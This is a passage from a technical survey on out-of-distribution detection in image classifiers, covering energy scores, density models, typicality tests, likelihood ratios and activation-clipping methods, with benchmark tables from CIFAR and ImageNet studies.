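The direct repair is to train p(x) as well as p(y|x). Grathwohl and colleagues did this with their joint energy-based model, which splits the log density of an image and its label into two terms:

log p(x, y) = log p(y|x) + log p(x)

The first term is ordinary cross-entropy. The second trains the classifier's free energy, E(x), as an energy-based model, lowering it on training images and raising it on samples from the model. Adding an offset g(x) to the energy now changes the loss unless g is constant, because it shifts the energies of the training images relative to those of the samples. The trained model gives a density over pixel values that have been scaled to between -1 and 1, with a little noise added.

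Each training iteration uses a batch of labelled images and a batch of generated samples. The starting points for the samples usually come from a store of 10,000 earlier ones, but each has a 5% chance of being random noise instead. The sampler takes 20 Langevin steps toward lower energy, and the training update then lowers the energy of the real images and raises that of the samples.

On CIFAR-10, the joint model classified 92.9% of test images correctly, compared with 95.8% for a standard network of the same type. Most of the difference came from removing batch normalisation, a layer that rescales activations using the other images in the batch. That change alone raised the error from 4.2% to 6.4%. Training on log p(x|y) instead of the two terms above had a much larger effect, reducing accuracy to 30.1%.

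Each Langevin step takes about as much computation as one iteration of ordinary classifier training, so 20 steps per iteration increase computation roughly twentyfold. Starting every walk from scratch would have required at least 80 steps to keep training stable. The models still regularly diverged. Occasionally a stored sample had a much higher energy than the rest and produced a gradient orders of magnitude larger. Clipping gradients and discarding such samples either failed to solve the problem or harmed the model, so the researchers restarted from saved checkpoints with a new random seed, lowered the learning rate or doubled the number of Langevin steps.

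The resulting density is also approximate. With their step size of 1, a valid Langevin sampler needs noise with a standard deviation of 1.41, but they used 0.01. The walks were therefore close to plain gradient descent and did not visit images in proportion to the model's density. Z is unknown, so nobody can check the density directly against held-out images. The generated images give some indication of what the density measured. The 100 with the highest log p(x) were all cars. Within a class, high-density images had a centred object on a white background, and low-density images had colourful backgrounds such as forest.

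### Densities over features

The other repairs estimate the density of a network's features. There are hundreds of features instead of thousands of pixels, and they drop much of the background detail that affects a pixel density. However, the result is a density over features, not images. If the network gives a badger the same features as a dog, both images get the same density.

Morteza and Li's method restores the quadratic term that a linear last layer leaves out. They compute the average feature vector u_k of each class and a covariance matrix Σ shared by all the classes, which describes how the features spread around those averages. For an image with features h, the logits are:

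f_k = -(h - u_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h - u_k) / 2

The log-sum-exp of these logits equals the log density of the features plus a constant if the features of each class are Gaussian, all classes share one covariance and all are equally common. If the classes are not equally common, weighting each by its frequency restores the equality. The method needs one pass over the training images and no retraining.

On CIFAR-100, Morteza and Li's score lowered the average FPR95 from 73.60% with the ordinary energy score to 57.03%. The Mahalanobis detector, which uses only the nearest class average, reached 57.01%. Morteza and Li expected the two to perform similarly, because log-sum-exp is a smooth version of the maximum. The gain therefore came from measuring distances among features, and the exact density formula added nothing measurable. On CIFAR-10, their score raised FPR95 from 33.01% to 37.21%, although AUROC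 improved from 91.88% to 93.23%.

Burapacheep and Li change the network's training instead. Their intrinsic likelihood method scales each feature vector z to length 1, so that all images lie on the surface of a sphere, and gives each class a direction μ_k on it. The model for each class is a von Mises-Fisher distribution, which resembles a bell curve on a sphere:

p(z|k) = C(κ) exp(κ μ_k · z)

The number κ sets how tightly a class clusters around its direction, and C(κ) makes the density integrate to one. Both are the same for every class. With K equally common classes, adding up the class densities gives:

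log p(z) = log Σ_k exp(μ_k · z / τ) + log(C(κ) / K)

where τ = 1/κ. The final term does not depend on the image. Theorem 3.1 follows directly: the score τ log Σ_k exp(μ_k · z / τ) ranks images exactly as the model's log p(z) does. Z is finite because a sphere has a finite surface, and the network cannot add an arbitrary offset because each logit must equal μ_k · z / τ. At τ = 0.1, a feature vector in exactly the direction of its class gets a logit of 10, and one at 60 degrees to it gets 5. If the other classes contribute little, the density differs by a factor of about 148.

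The theorem still concerns the model's density, not the data's. Burapacheep and Li train the network with cross-entropy on the labels. Suppose the true density of class k on the sphere were proportional to r(z) exp(κ μ_k · z), with the same function r(z) and the same constant of proportionality for every class. Then r(z) would cancel from the class probabilities, just as exp(g(x)) does in the softmax, so cross-entropy could not reveal it. The constraint fixes the formula for the score, but whether the training images follow the assumed distribution has to be tested empirically. Burapacheep and Li also trained their CIFAR networks at τ = 0.1 but scored images at 0.05, so the score is the log density of a mixture with clusters twice as concentrated as in training.

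The method detects unfamiliar images well. With ImageNet as the training set, its average far-OOD FPR95 was 15.27%, compared with 38.39% for the energy score of an ordinary classifier. On NINCO, a near-OOD collection, it was 48.15% compared with 60.58%. The two methods differ in training as well as in score, so CIDER is a closer comparison. It is an earlier method that also trains with von Mises-Fisher distributions but scores images by their distance to neighbouring training images. Its FPR95 was 24.24% on the far-OOD collections and 57.42% on NINCO. On CIFAR-100, the newer method's near-OOD FPR95 was 61.83%, worse than the 58.84% for the simplest baseline, the softmax confidence of an ordinary classifier.

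### Fitting an energy model to the features

Gaussian and von Mises-Fisher distributions are simple shapes, and real features may not fit them. Lafon, Rambour and Thome (2024), in *Energy Correction Model in the Feature Space for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, let a small neural network learn the difference. Their density combines a Gaussian mixture q(z), fitted in the same way as Morteza and Li's, with a learned energy:

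p(z) ∝ exp(-E_θ(z)) q(z)

θ stands for the network's parameters. Training lowers E_θ on the features of real images and raises it on features sampled with Langevin steps. It leaves the classifier unchanged, and the sampler runs only a six-layer network on feature vectors, which takes much less compute than running the whole classifier on pixels, as the joint model does.

The Gaussian part compensates for a weakness of the sampler. When data form many separate clusters, the walks rarely cross between them, and the energy comes out wrong for the clusters they miss. Lafon and colleagues showed this with nine cross-shaped clusters on a three-by-three grid. An energy model alone did not cover all nine, but the Gaussian mixture and the combined model did. In the combined model, each walk starts from a sample of the Gaussian mixture, and a penalty keeps E_θ small so that the Gaussian energy dominates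 far from the data.

They tested the parts separately on features from a ResNet-34 classifier. The table gives percentages averaged over six OOD collections, except in the last column, which covers Textures and SVHN.

| Score | CIFAR-10 FPR95 | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-100 FPR95 | CIFAR-100 AUROC | CIFAR-100 far-OOD FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy from logits | 32.6 | 91.8 | 74.3 | 79.0 | 57.7 |
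| Gaussian mixture only | 35.1 | 93.3 | 66.2 | 81.3 | 28.3 |
| Energy model only | 31.3 | 93.5 | 76.4 | 78.9 | 63.0 |
| Both combined | 32.4 | 93.7 | 65.0 | 81.9 | 27.0 |

Without the Gaussian part, the energy model did slightly better on FPR95 with ten classes but worse than the logits with a hundred, which fits the explanation that the sampler misses clusters. The combined model improved on the logits mainly for far-OOD images. For the CIFAR-100 network, its average FPR95 on the two near-OOD collections, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, was 82.9%, compared with 80.0% for the logit energy, so a better density over features did not help where the features overlap.

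*Hybrid Energy Based Model in the Feature Space for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) describes a related method that corrects and combines several existing detectors, and it reported state-of-the-art results at the time on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. In its examples with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, a detector based on Gaussian features and one based on logit energy catch different scene photographs. If both closely followed the same density, they would tend to catch the same ones.

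### House numbers against CIFAR-10

The joint model is a classifier whose training also fits its energy to the density of images. If the energy score worked by approximating that density, the joint model's energy should detect unfamiliar images better than an ordinary classifier's. The table gives AUROC for models trained on CIFAR-10. The figures for the ordinary classifier's energy come from Liu and colleagues, and the rest come from Grathwohl and colleagues. Glow is a generative model that computes its densities exactly, and IGEBM is an energy-based model of images trained with Langevin sampling.

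| Model and score | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, log p(x) | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| IGEBM, log p(x) | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Joint model, log p(x) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Joint model, softmax confidence | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Ordinary classifier, softmax confidence | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Ordinary classifier, energy score | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.78 |

A second NeurIPS referee was puzzled by the gap on the SVHN house numbers between 0.67 for the joint model's log p(x) and 0.91 for the ordinary energy score. The two scores differ only by a constant within one network, but the energies of two networks can differ by any function g(x). Training on pixel density changed that function in a way that made detection worse.

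The two classifiers also differed in architecture and training, so those differences could explain part of the gap between 0.67 and 0.91. The comparison between 0.67 and 0.89 is cleaner because both scores come from the same joint network. Its class probabilities separated house numbers from CIFAR-10 images much better than its density did, and they also did better on CIFAR-100 and on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. The SVHN results give no sign that the ordinary energy score's 0.91 depends on anything beyond the class evidence, since softmax confidence reached 0.93 in Grathwohl and colleagues' classifier and 0.92 in Liu and colleagues'.

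The joint model's poor sampler may explain part of its low score, since a badly estimated density would be a poor detector even if the correct density were a good one. Glow is trained without a sampler, however, and its AUROC of 0.05 means that it gave most house numbers a higher density than most images of the kind it was trained on.

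## What a correct density would and would not tell you

Suppose a training method fixed the offset that cross-entropy leaves free, so that E(x) equalled -log p(x) plus a constant for every image. The user could then calculate how much denser the training distribution is at one input than at another. These relative densities might still not identify unfamiliar inputs, and Glow's result on house numbers is a reason to doubt that they would.

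### House numbers with higher densities than the training data

*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) tested three kinds of generative model. Glow is a normalizing flow, an invertible network that turns an image into a list of numbers with a Gaussian distribution. The image's density then follows exactly from the list's. PixelCNN predicts each pixel from the ones before it. A variational autoencoder compresses an image to a short code and reconstructs it, and its density can only be approximated.

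They reported results in bits per dimension, which is -log₂ p(x) divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower figure means a higher density.

| Glow trained on | Its own test images | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST, small pictures of clothing | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST handwritten digits) |

Over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR image, a gap of 1.075 bits per dimension adds up to about 2,290 nats, the unit of the natural logarithm. Nearly the whole distribution of scores for SVHN's house-number images had shifted upwards, so a few outliers did not cause the gap. PixelCNN and the variational autoencoder showed the same pattern on both pairs. Glow trained on CelebA faces also gave SVHN a higher density than CelebA, and Glow trained on ImageNet gave SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 higher densities than ImageNet. The reverse did not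 happen when Glow was trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10.

Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glows left the gap almost unchanged. The gap was present throughout training, so stopping early would not have helped either. Images of a single colour had the highest density, at 0.589 bits per dimension under the CIFAR-10 model, so a detector that accepted low-energy inputs would accept a blank image more readily than a photograph of a dog.

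### Why simple images get high densities

Nalisnick and colleagues traced the gap to variance. SVHN and CIFAR-10 have similar average pixel values, but SVHN's vary less in all three colour channels, so SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, as they put it. They approximated the log density of a simplified version of Glow around the shared average, and the approximation predicts a higher density for the dataset with less variance, whatever the network's parameters. They also raised the likelihood of images from both datasets by moving the pixel values towards mid-grey.

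Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, give a more general account. If the test inputs come from a distribution Q, their average log density under a model is:

average log p(x) = -KL(Q ‖ model) - H(Q)

The KL divergence is zero when Q matches the model and grows with the mismatch. The entropy H(Q) measures how spread out Q is. The mismatch lowers the log density of unfamiliar data, but low entropy can raise it by more.

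For example, suppose the familiar data follow a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, and the unfamiliar data follow the same Gaussian with its standard deviation reduced to 0.8. Under a perfect model of the familiar data, the mismatch between the two distributions lowers the unfamiliar data's average log density by 133 nats, but their lower entropy raises it by 686 nats. Their average log density is therefore 553 nats higher than that of the familiar data.

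In *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) instead attribute the failure to what flows learn. They found that flows learn correlations between neighbouring pixels and transformations that are not specific to the training images. A smooth picture of a house number fits these correlations as well as a photograph of a horse does.

### High density is not the same as typical

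The standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions also shows how a point can have a very high density and almost never occur. Its energy is half the squared distance from the origin:

E(x) = |x|² / 2

The origin has energy 0. A sample's squared length is the sum of the squares of 3,072 standard normal variables, and each square averages 1. The energy is half that sum, so it averages 1,536, with a standard deviation of about 39. The log density at the origin is therefore about 1,536 nats higher than at a typical sample. But samples lie about √3,072, or 55.4, from the origin, and none fall near it.

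This is because a ball around the origin with half that radius has about 10^925 times less volume than the full ball. The density at its surface is only about 10^500 times higher than at the surface of the full ball, which is too little to make up for the smaller volume. The chance that a sample falls inside the smaller ball is less than one in 10^424.

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this by centring such a Gaussian on a uniformly grey image. The grey image has the highest density, but no sample resembles it. An energy threshold that accepts 95% of samples would be about 1,600, so it would also accept the grey image.

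They proposed testing whether an input lies in the model's typical set, which contains the inputs whose -log p(x) is close to its average, the entropy. Inputs fail the test if their density is unusually high or unusually low. The test estimates the entropy from the training images and uses held-out images to set the permitted deviation. In the Gaussian example, the data with standard deviation 0.8 have energies around 983. That is 14 standard deviations below the model's average energy, so the test catches essentially all of them.

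The test is less sensitive on real images. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and a false-alarm rate of about 1%, it flagged every batch of ten SVHN images but only 42% of pairs. The gap here, 2,290 nats, would be 58 standard deviations in the Gaussian. Since the test still missed more than half of the pairs, the densities of photographs must vary far more than those of Gaussian samples. Many applications also need a decision on a single image, with no batch to average over.

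Larger batches do not always help. The same Glow flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even with 150 images per batch. Glow trained on CelebA gave faces, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 nearly the same distribution of log-likelihoods, so no threshold on the log-likelihood could separate them.

A learned model's typical set can also be too large. In an experiment with a known distribution, *Testing for Typicality with Respect to an Ensemble of Learned Distributions* (2020) found that each learned model's typical set contained almost all the real samples, but only about 40% of each model's own samples were typical of the real distribution. A test based on one of these sets would therefore accept inputs that the real distribution almost never produces.

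Even a perfect density model would fail to detect some unfamiliar data. Suppose the familiar data are standard Gaussian vectors, and an unfamiliar source produces vectors that are zero except for the first value, whose size is drawn from the distribution of Gaussian vector lengths. The energies of the two sources then have the same distribution, so density and typicality both give an AUROC of 0.5, although the vectors look nothing alike. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves that every score computed from the familiar distribution fails in this way on some unfamiliar data. Anyone claiming that a detector works therefore needs to say which unfamiliar data it works on.

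### The same data in other coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, object to density even when the model is exact and the data have few dimensions. Density is probability per unit of volume, so it depends on the units. If an increasing function f turns each x into z = f(x), then:

density of z = p(x) / f'(x)

Where f stretches the axis, the density falls, and where f squeezes it, the density rises.

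Suppose familiar inputs follow a standard normal distribution with density p, and unfamiliar ones follow the same curve centred at 2, with density q. We can replace each x by z = Φ(x), the proportion of familiar inputs below x. The slope of Φ at x is p(x), so the density of z for familiar inputs is p(x) / p(x) = 1 everywhere between 0 and 1.

| Point | Familiar density in x | Familiar density in z | q / p in either |
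|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0, z = 0.5 | 0.399 | 1 | 0.14 |
| x = 2, z = 0.977 | 0.054 | 1 | 7.39 |

In the original coordinate x, the familiar density separates the two sources with an AUROC of 0.855. In the new coordinate z, every point has the same energy, so the AUROC is 0.5, and a typicality test also fails. The change of coordinate loses no information, because x can be recovered from z. The ratio q/p is the same in both coordinates, since the slope cancels, and it gives an AUROC of 0.921 in each.

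A change of coordinates f adds log f'(x) to the energy, much as the free offset in a classifier's logits changes its energy without changing its predictions. Le Lan and Dinh prove that a transformation can put points in almost any order of density. They also prove that in two or more dimensions, a transformation can swap the densities of a familiar and an unfamiliar point while leaving the distribution unchanged.

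Ordinary image processing makes such changes. Suppose bright pixels are more common than dark ones, with density 2v for a stored brightness v between 0 and 1. Brightness 0.9 then has density 1.8, and brightness 0.1 has density 0.2. Converting stored brightness to light intensity means raising it to a power of roughly 2.2. After the conversion, the bright pixel has density 0.93 and the dark one has density 1.44.

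Le Lan and Dinh also built an example in unmodified pixel colours. Almost all the pixels are near-black, about one in a thousand is white, and one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey. The white pixels look like the outliers. But the near-black shades cover a thousand times as much colour space as the white ones, so the two groups have equal density. An exact density model flags only the dark grey pixels.

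Stored images take a finite number of values, and relabelling those values does not change their probabilities. Le Lan and Dinh accept that their construction does not apply directly to this case, but they argue that the probabilities depend on how someone chose to round or group the values.

### Comparing with a background

Bayes' rule also uses the ratio in the table. The probability that an input is unfamiliar depends on how likely the unfamiliar source is to produce it, compared with the familiar source, and a density model estimates only how likely the familiar source is to produce it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* shows the consequence with the same two normal curves. As the model's centre moves from its correct value of 0 towards minus infinity, the model describes familiar data less and less accurately, but its ranking of inputs by density gets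 closer to the ranking by the ratio, and the AUROC rises from 0.855 towards 0.921.

Likelihood-ratio detectors replace the unknown q with a background model r and score each input by log p(x) - log r(x). Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem show that the entropy of the incoming data cancels from the average of this score, so plain images no longer get an automatic advantage. For the background, Ren and colleagues trained a model on randomly altered copies of the familiar data, Schirrmeister and colleagues trained one on 80 million small images, and Serrà and colleagues used the length of the image file after compression with a format such as PNG, where a shorter file means a higher r(x). A blank image has a high p(x), but it also compresses to almost nothing, so subtracting log r(x) removes most of its advantage.

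Each background is a guess about what unfamiliar inputs look like, and a poor guess can make detection worse. *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022) compared several corrections on a variational autoencoder trained on FashionMNIST. The table gives AUROC on five of its test sets.

| Unfamiliar set | Likelihood | Ratio to background | Compression correction | Likelihood regret |
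|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.165 | 0.864 | 0.932 | 0.961 |
| KMNIST Japanese characters | 0.630 | 0.967 | 0.629 | 0.992 |
| SVHN house numbers | 0.998 | 0.546 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| LSUN scenes | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.508 | 0.995 |
| Random noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.490 | 0.999 |

Both the background ratio and the compression correction fixed the failure on MNIST. But the ratio could barely detect SVHN, and the compression correction did no better than chance on scenes and noise, which compress badly. Likelihood regret measures how much an image's likelihood rises when the autoencoder's encoder is refitted to that image alone. It did well on all five sets, but it requires an optimisation run for every input.

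### Whether the model is at fault

Zhang and colleagues argue that nobody would expect to draw a house number from the true distribution of CIFAR-10 images, even with infinitely many samples. If so, house numbers would have zero density under that distribution, a perfect model would reach an AUROC of 1, and Glow's 2,290 nats would be estimation error. They add that if the two distributions did overlap, no detector, including a typicality test, could separate them perfectly.

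Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, take the opposite view. They argue that a failed likelihood test need not mean the model is wrong, since the typical set and the high-density region can differ. Le Lan and Dinh object that even slight Gaussian noise gives every image a positive density, so the sources always overlap. But the overlap can be tiny. If a photograph of a house number differs from the nearest familiar photograph by 0.1 in every pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 lowers its log density by about 150,000 nats. A perfect model would still give it a density low enough to reject it easily. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem concede that poor fit is probably part of the explanation, because real models never assign the extremely low densities that fully separate sources would imply.

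Better fit has not reliably produced better detection, though. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* fitted Gaussian mixtures to the ImageNet features of a ResNet-50 classifier, then degraded the fit by replacing the estimated covariance, step by step, with the identity matrix. Detection improved at every step. Among normalizing flows of different sizes trained on CelebA, those with higher likelihoods were not consistently better at detecting CIFAR-10. None of these models is close to perfect, so the results don't refute Zhang and colleagues' claim about a perfect model, but they do mean that an engineer can't use held-out likelihood to choose a detector.

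### Energy-based models trained as densities

One might expect energy-based models to do better than flows, because they need no invertible layers and can discard details of the image. Elflein, Charpentier and colleagues (2021) tested this in *On Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models* with three training methods: contrastive divergence with Langevin samples; sliced score matching, which fits the gradient of the log density, a quantity that does not involve Z; and VERA, which trains a second network to supply the samples. They trained on CIFAR-10, FashionMNIST and two tables of measurements, and removed some classes from the tables to use as unfamiliar data.

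The metric was average precision, where higher is better. Relative to the energy score of an ordinary classifier, contrastive divergence raised it by 62.9% on average, VERA by 55.0% and score matching by 36.4%. Much of the gain came from the tabular datasets. On one of them the classifier scored 33 and contrastive divergence 98, while on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 the classifier had the best result. Relative to normalizing flows, the average changes were much smaller, at 11.9%, 4.3% and -4.3% respectively.

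Training was also unstable. On SVHN, contrastive divergence averaged 60.7, compared with 47.5 for the classifier and 31.6 for the flow, but its standard deviation across runs was 24.6. Elflein (2021) concludes in a longer study, *Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models*, that plain energy-based models have no inherent advantage over other density estimators on most datasets.

Information about the classes helped more than the choice of training method. Adding a cross-entropy loss, as in the joint energy-based model, improved detection of unfamiliar real data by 29.6% on average but worsened detection of artificial inputs, such as noise and uniform images, by 11.7%. Giving the cross-entropy loss more weight made the density rise exponentially with distance from the training data, as it does with linear logits.

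Training the energy model on a classifier's features instead of pixels improved average precision by 53.7% on real unfamiliar images and by 11.0% on artificial ones. Narrow layers that forced the network to compress its features also helped on real images with all three training methods. Elflein and colleagues infer that energy-based models of pixels, like other generative models, tend to give high density to any natural, structured image.

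### Scores from diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to predict the noise added to an image. Up to a scale factor, the prediction is minus the gradient of the log density of noisy images, so the model carries information about density without computing it. In *Geometry over Density*, Li, Qin and colleagues (2026) add noise to the input at many levels and record the total squared size of the predictions and their total squared change from one level to the next. They call both numbers energies, but neither is the E(x) of an energy-based model.

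The detector compares these two numbers with those of about 100 familiar images. If d_i is the distance to the i-th of these images, the score is:

-T log Σ_i exp(-d_i / T)

This is the free-energy formula with distances in place of negative logits. An input scores as unfamiliar if its two numbers are unusually low or unusually high, as in a typicality test. The diffusion model was trained on CelebA faces, and Li and colleagues did not retrain it for other datasets. The table gives AUROC with CIFAR-10 as the familiar set.

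| Score | SVHN | CelebA | Textures | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.046 | 0.559 | 0.579 | 0.555 |
| IGEBM, energy-based model | 0.581 | 0.539 | 0.448 | 0.503 |
| DDPM-OOD, diffusion reconstruction error | 0.085 | 0.539 | 0.396 | 0.520 |
| DiffPath, diffusion path statistics | 0.910 | 0.897 | 0.923 | 0.590 |
| Li and colleagues | 0.951 | 0.965 | 0.883 | 0.547 |

A diffusion model does not solve the problem by itself, since reconstruction error does almost as badly as likelihood on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. The two methods that follow the predictions across noise levels do far better on SVHN, CelebA and Textures, but they are still close to chance on CIFAR-100, the near-OOD set. Li and colleagues report 77.4% for that test elsewhere in the same paper, and by either figure it is the hardest of their twelve.

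## Improving the score: changing activations or training with outliers

With the plain energy score, Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-100 network accepted almost three quarters of unfamiliar images. An engineer can try to improve the score without retraining the classifier by changing the activations that reach its last layer, or that layer's weights, before computing the log-sum-exp. Another option is to retrain the classifier with an added loss that lowers the energy of training images and raises the energy of a chosen set of outliers.

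### How a few activations inflate the score

Each logit is a weighted sum of the activations in the layer before it, plus a constant called the bias:

f_k(x) = Σ_i w_ik h_i(x) + b_k

The energy score is never below the largest logit, so one very large activation with a positive weight can raise it as much as several moderate ones. Suppose four units each connect to the cat logit with weight 1 and to the dog and fox logits with weight -0.5, and all other activations and biases are zero.

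| Photograph | Activations | Logits (cat, dog, fox) | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 3, 3, 2, 2 | 10, -5, -5 | 10.0 |
| Badger | 1, 1, 1, 9 | 12, -6, -6 | 12.0 |

The badger gets the higher score, although three of the four units barely respond to it. The fourth might have learned to respond to faint stripes in cat fur, so a badger's bold stripes activate it far more strongly. Cross-entropy does not prevent this, because the training data contained no badgers.

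Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features*, observe that a channel's activations over the training images roughly follow a bell curve. They suspect that a classifier models extreme values poorly because they are rare in training. Xu and Yang (2026), in *Shaping Parameter Contribution Patterns for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found a related weakness in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. A small share of the last layer's weights supplied most of the logit for a class such as "airplane", so an unfamiliar image could get a confident prediction just by triggering the matching units.

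### Clipping

ReAct, a method from 2021, replaces each activation h with min(h, c) before the last layer. With c = 3, the cat photograph keeps its score of 10. The badger photograph's activations become 1, 1, 1 and 3, which lowers its score to 6, so a threshold of 8 now separates the two.

The engineer chooses c as a percentile of the activations on in-distribution images, so that clipping leaves most of them unchanged. The engineer then has to set the rejection threshold from held-out images' scores, computed with clipping. The classifier can still take its label from the unclipped logits, so accuracy stays the same.

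Zhu and colleagues' method, BATS, limits the output of each batch-normalised channel to between μ - λσ and μ + λσ. Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation to which batch normalisation rescales the channel, and the network already stores both. If the channel follows a bell curve, λ = 1 reduces its variance to 52% of the original and lowers the mean activation after the ReLU by 0.083σ. At λ = 2, the variance is still 92% of the original and the mean falls by only 0.008σ. A small λ therefore removes more of the erratic variation but distorts the features more, so λ has to be a compromise between the two. Networks without batch normalisation, including most vision transformers, do not store μ and σ.

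Clipping stops the score from growing without limit, but it does not make the score fall as inputs move away from the data, so it does not turn the score into a density. In the earlier one-dimensional example with linear logits, the score was 2 at a class centre, x = 2, and 18 at x = 10, where data almost never occur. Clipping x at 3 lowers the score at x = 10 to 4, which is still higher than the score at the class centre.

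### Pruning and scaling

DICE removes weights instead of limiting activations. It multiplies each weight in the last layer by its unit's average activation over the training set, keeps the weights with the largest products and sets the rest to zero. If the four units' averages are proportional to the cat photograph's activations, keeping half of the cat weights leaves the first two. The cat logit is then 6 for the cat photograph and 2 for the badger. But if the badger's spike had been in the first unit, DICE would have kept that unit's weight, and the badger's cat logit would have been 10.

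ASH works on each image separately. It sets the image's smallest activations to zero and, in one version, multiplies the remaining ones by exp(r), where:

r = sum of all activations / sum of the activations kept

SCALE uses the same factor, exp(r), but removes no activations. If the largest two activations count as kept when computing r, then r is 10/6 for the cat and 12/10 for the badger. The factor is 5.29 for the cat and only 3.32 for the badger, because a single spike accounts for most of the badger's total. SCALE therefore gives the cat 52.9 and the badger 39.8, correctly ranking the cat higher. ASH also discards 4 units of the cat's activation and only 2 of the badger's, so it gives 31.8 and 33.2 and still ranks the badger higher.

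### Using the maps before pooling

*Catalyst* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) uses information unavailable to these methods. The last convolutional layer of a network such as ResNet produces a small grid of values for each channel, and a pooling step averages each grid into one activation. A four-by-four grid with one cell at 16 and the rest at 0 has the same average as a grid with every cell at 1, but their maxima are 16 and 1.

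Catalyst takes one statistic from each grid (the mean, standard deviation or maximum), caps it, adds up the capped values over all channels and multiplies the energy score by the total. Hassan and colleagues also tried adding the total to the score, which worked about as well but was fragile because it required a cap at or below the first percentile on ResNet-50.

They reran the earlier methods for comparison. The table gives FPR95 averaged over six OOD datasets for the CIFAR networks and four for the ImageNet networks.

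| Method | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, MobileNet-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 35.50 | 70.21 | 57.48 | 58.87 |
| ReAct | 29.76 | 57.76 | 30.77 | 48.91 |
| DICE | 30.98 | 55.66 | 35.65 | 41.07 |
| ReAct and DICE | 19.65 | 48.23 | 25.41 | 31.06 |
| ASH | 20.96 | 49.52 | 22.83 | 38.68 |
| SCALE | 21.05 | 48.10 | 21.89 | 34.28 |
| Catalyst (maximum) and ReAct | 13.19 | 34.66 | 17.64 | 29.33 |

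Every method outperformed plain energy on all four networks, and combinations helped further. ReAct complements DICE because its clipping limits spikes in the units that DICE keeps. The gains were smaller for near-OOD images. Catalyst was only slightly better than SCALE at distinguishing CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, and Hassan and colleagues suggest that the features of the two datasets are too similar.

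Each method has at least one setting to choose, whereas the plain energy score has none.

| Method | What it changes | What to tune |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | Caps each activation | Percentile that sets the cap |
| BATS | Limits batch-normalisation outputs | λ, the width of the range |
| DICE | Drops weights in the last layer | Share of weights to drop |
| ASH | Drops an image's small activations, then may rescale the rest | Share of activations to drop |
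| SCALE | Rescales all of an image's activations | Percentile that defines the large activations |
| Catalyst | Multiplies the final score | Statistic, and percentile for its cap |

Hassan and colleagues tuned their percentile without real OOD images. They added random noise to held-out familiar images, treated the results as unfamiliar and chose the percentile that best separated them from familiar images. Noise is easy to generate, but it doesn't resemble a real unfamiliar animal such as a badger, so the best percentile for noise may not be the best for near-OOD images.

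### Where the same methods fail

Other evaluations contradict these results. Xu and Yang compare their own method with published FPR95 figures for CIFAR-10 classifiers from OpenOOD, a standard benchmark.

| Method | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 48.17 | 31.72 |
| Energy | 61.34 | 41.69 |
| ReAct | 63.56 | 44.90 |
| DICE | 70.04 | 51.76 |
| SCALE | 80.45 | 67.53 |
| ASH | 86.78 | 79.03 |

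All four modifications made the energy score worse here, and energy was already worse than softmax confidence. ASH accepted 79% of far-OOD images, compared with 21% in Hassan and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test. Three of the test collections (Textures, SVHN and Places365) appear in both comparisons. OpenOOD's tuning probably does not explain the gap, because it uses held-out OOD images, which should help the methods. The gap more likely comes from how each group trained its classifiers, since these methods depend on the shape of the activations that training produces.

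Results also depend on the classifier's architecture. *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) tested several methods on four ImageNet classifiers, two of them convolutional networks (ResNet-50 and RegNet) and two transformers (ViT-B/16 and Swin-T). The table gives AUROC, averaged over near-OOD and far-OOD collections.

| Method | ResNet-50 | RegNet | ViT-B/16 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 80.63 | 87.13 | 79.78 | 81.53 |
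| Energy | 82.68 | 92.09 | 70.70 | 77.27 |
| ReAct | 85.52 | 83.62 | 77.48 | 81.93 |
| DICE | 82.01 | 81.17 | 73.84 | 54.46 |
| SCALE | 88.94 | 91.08 | 66.97 | 70.66 |

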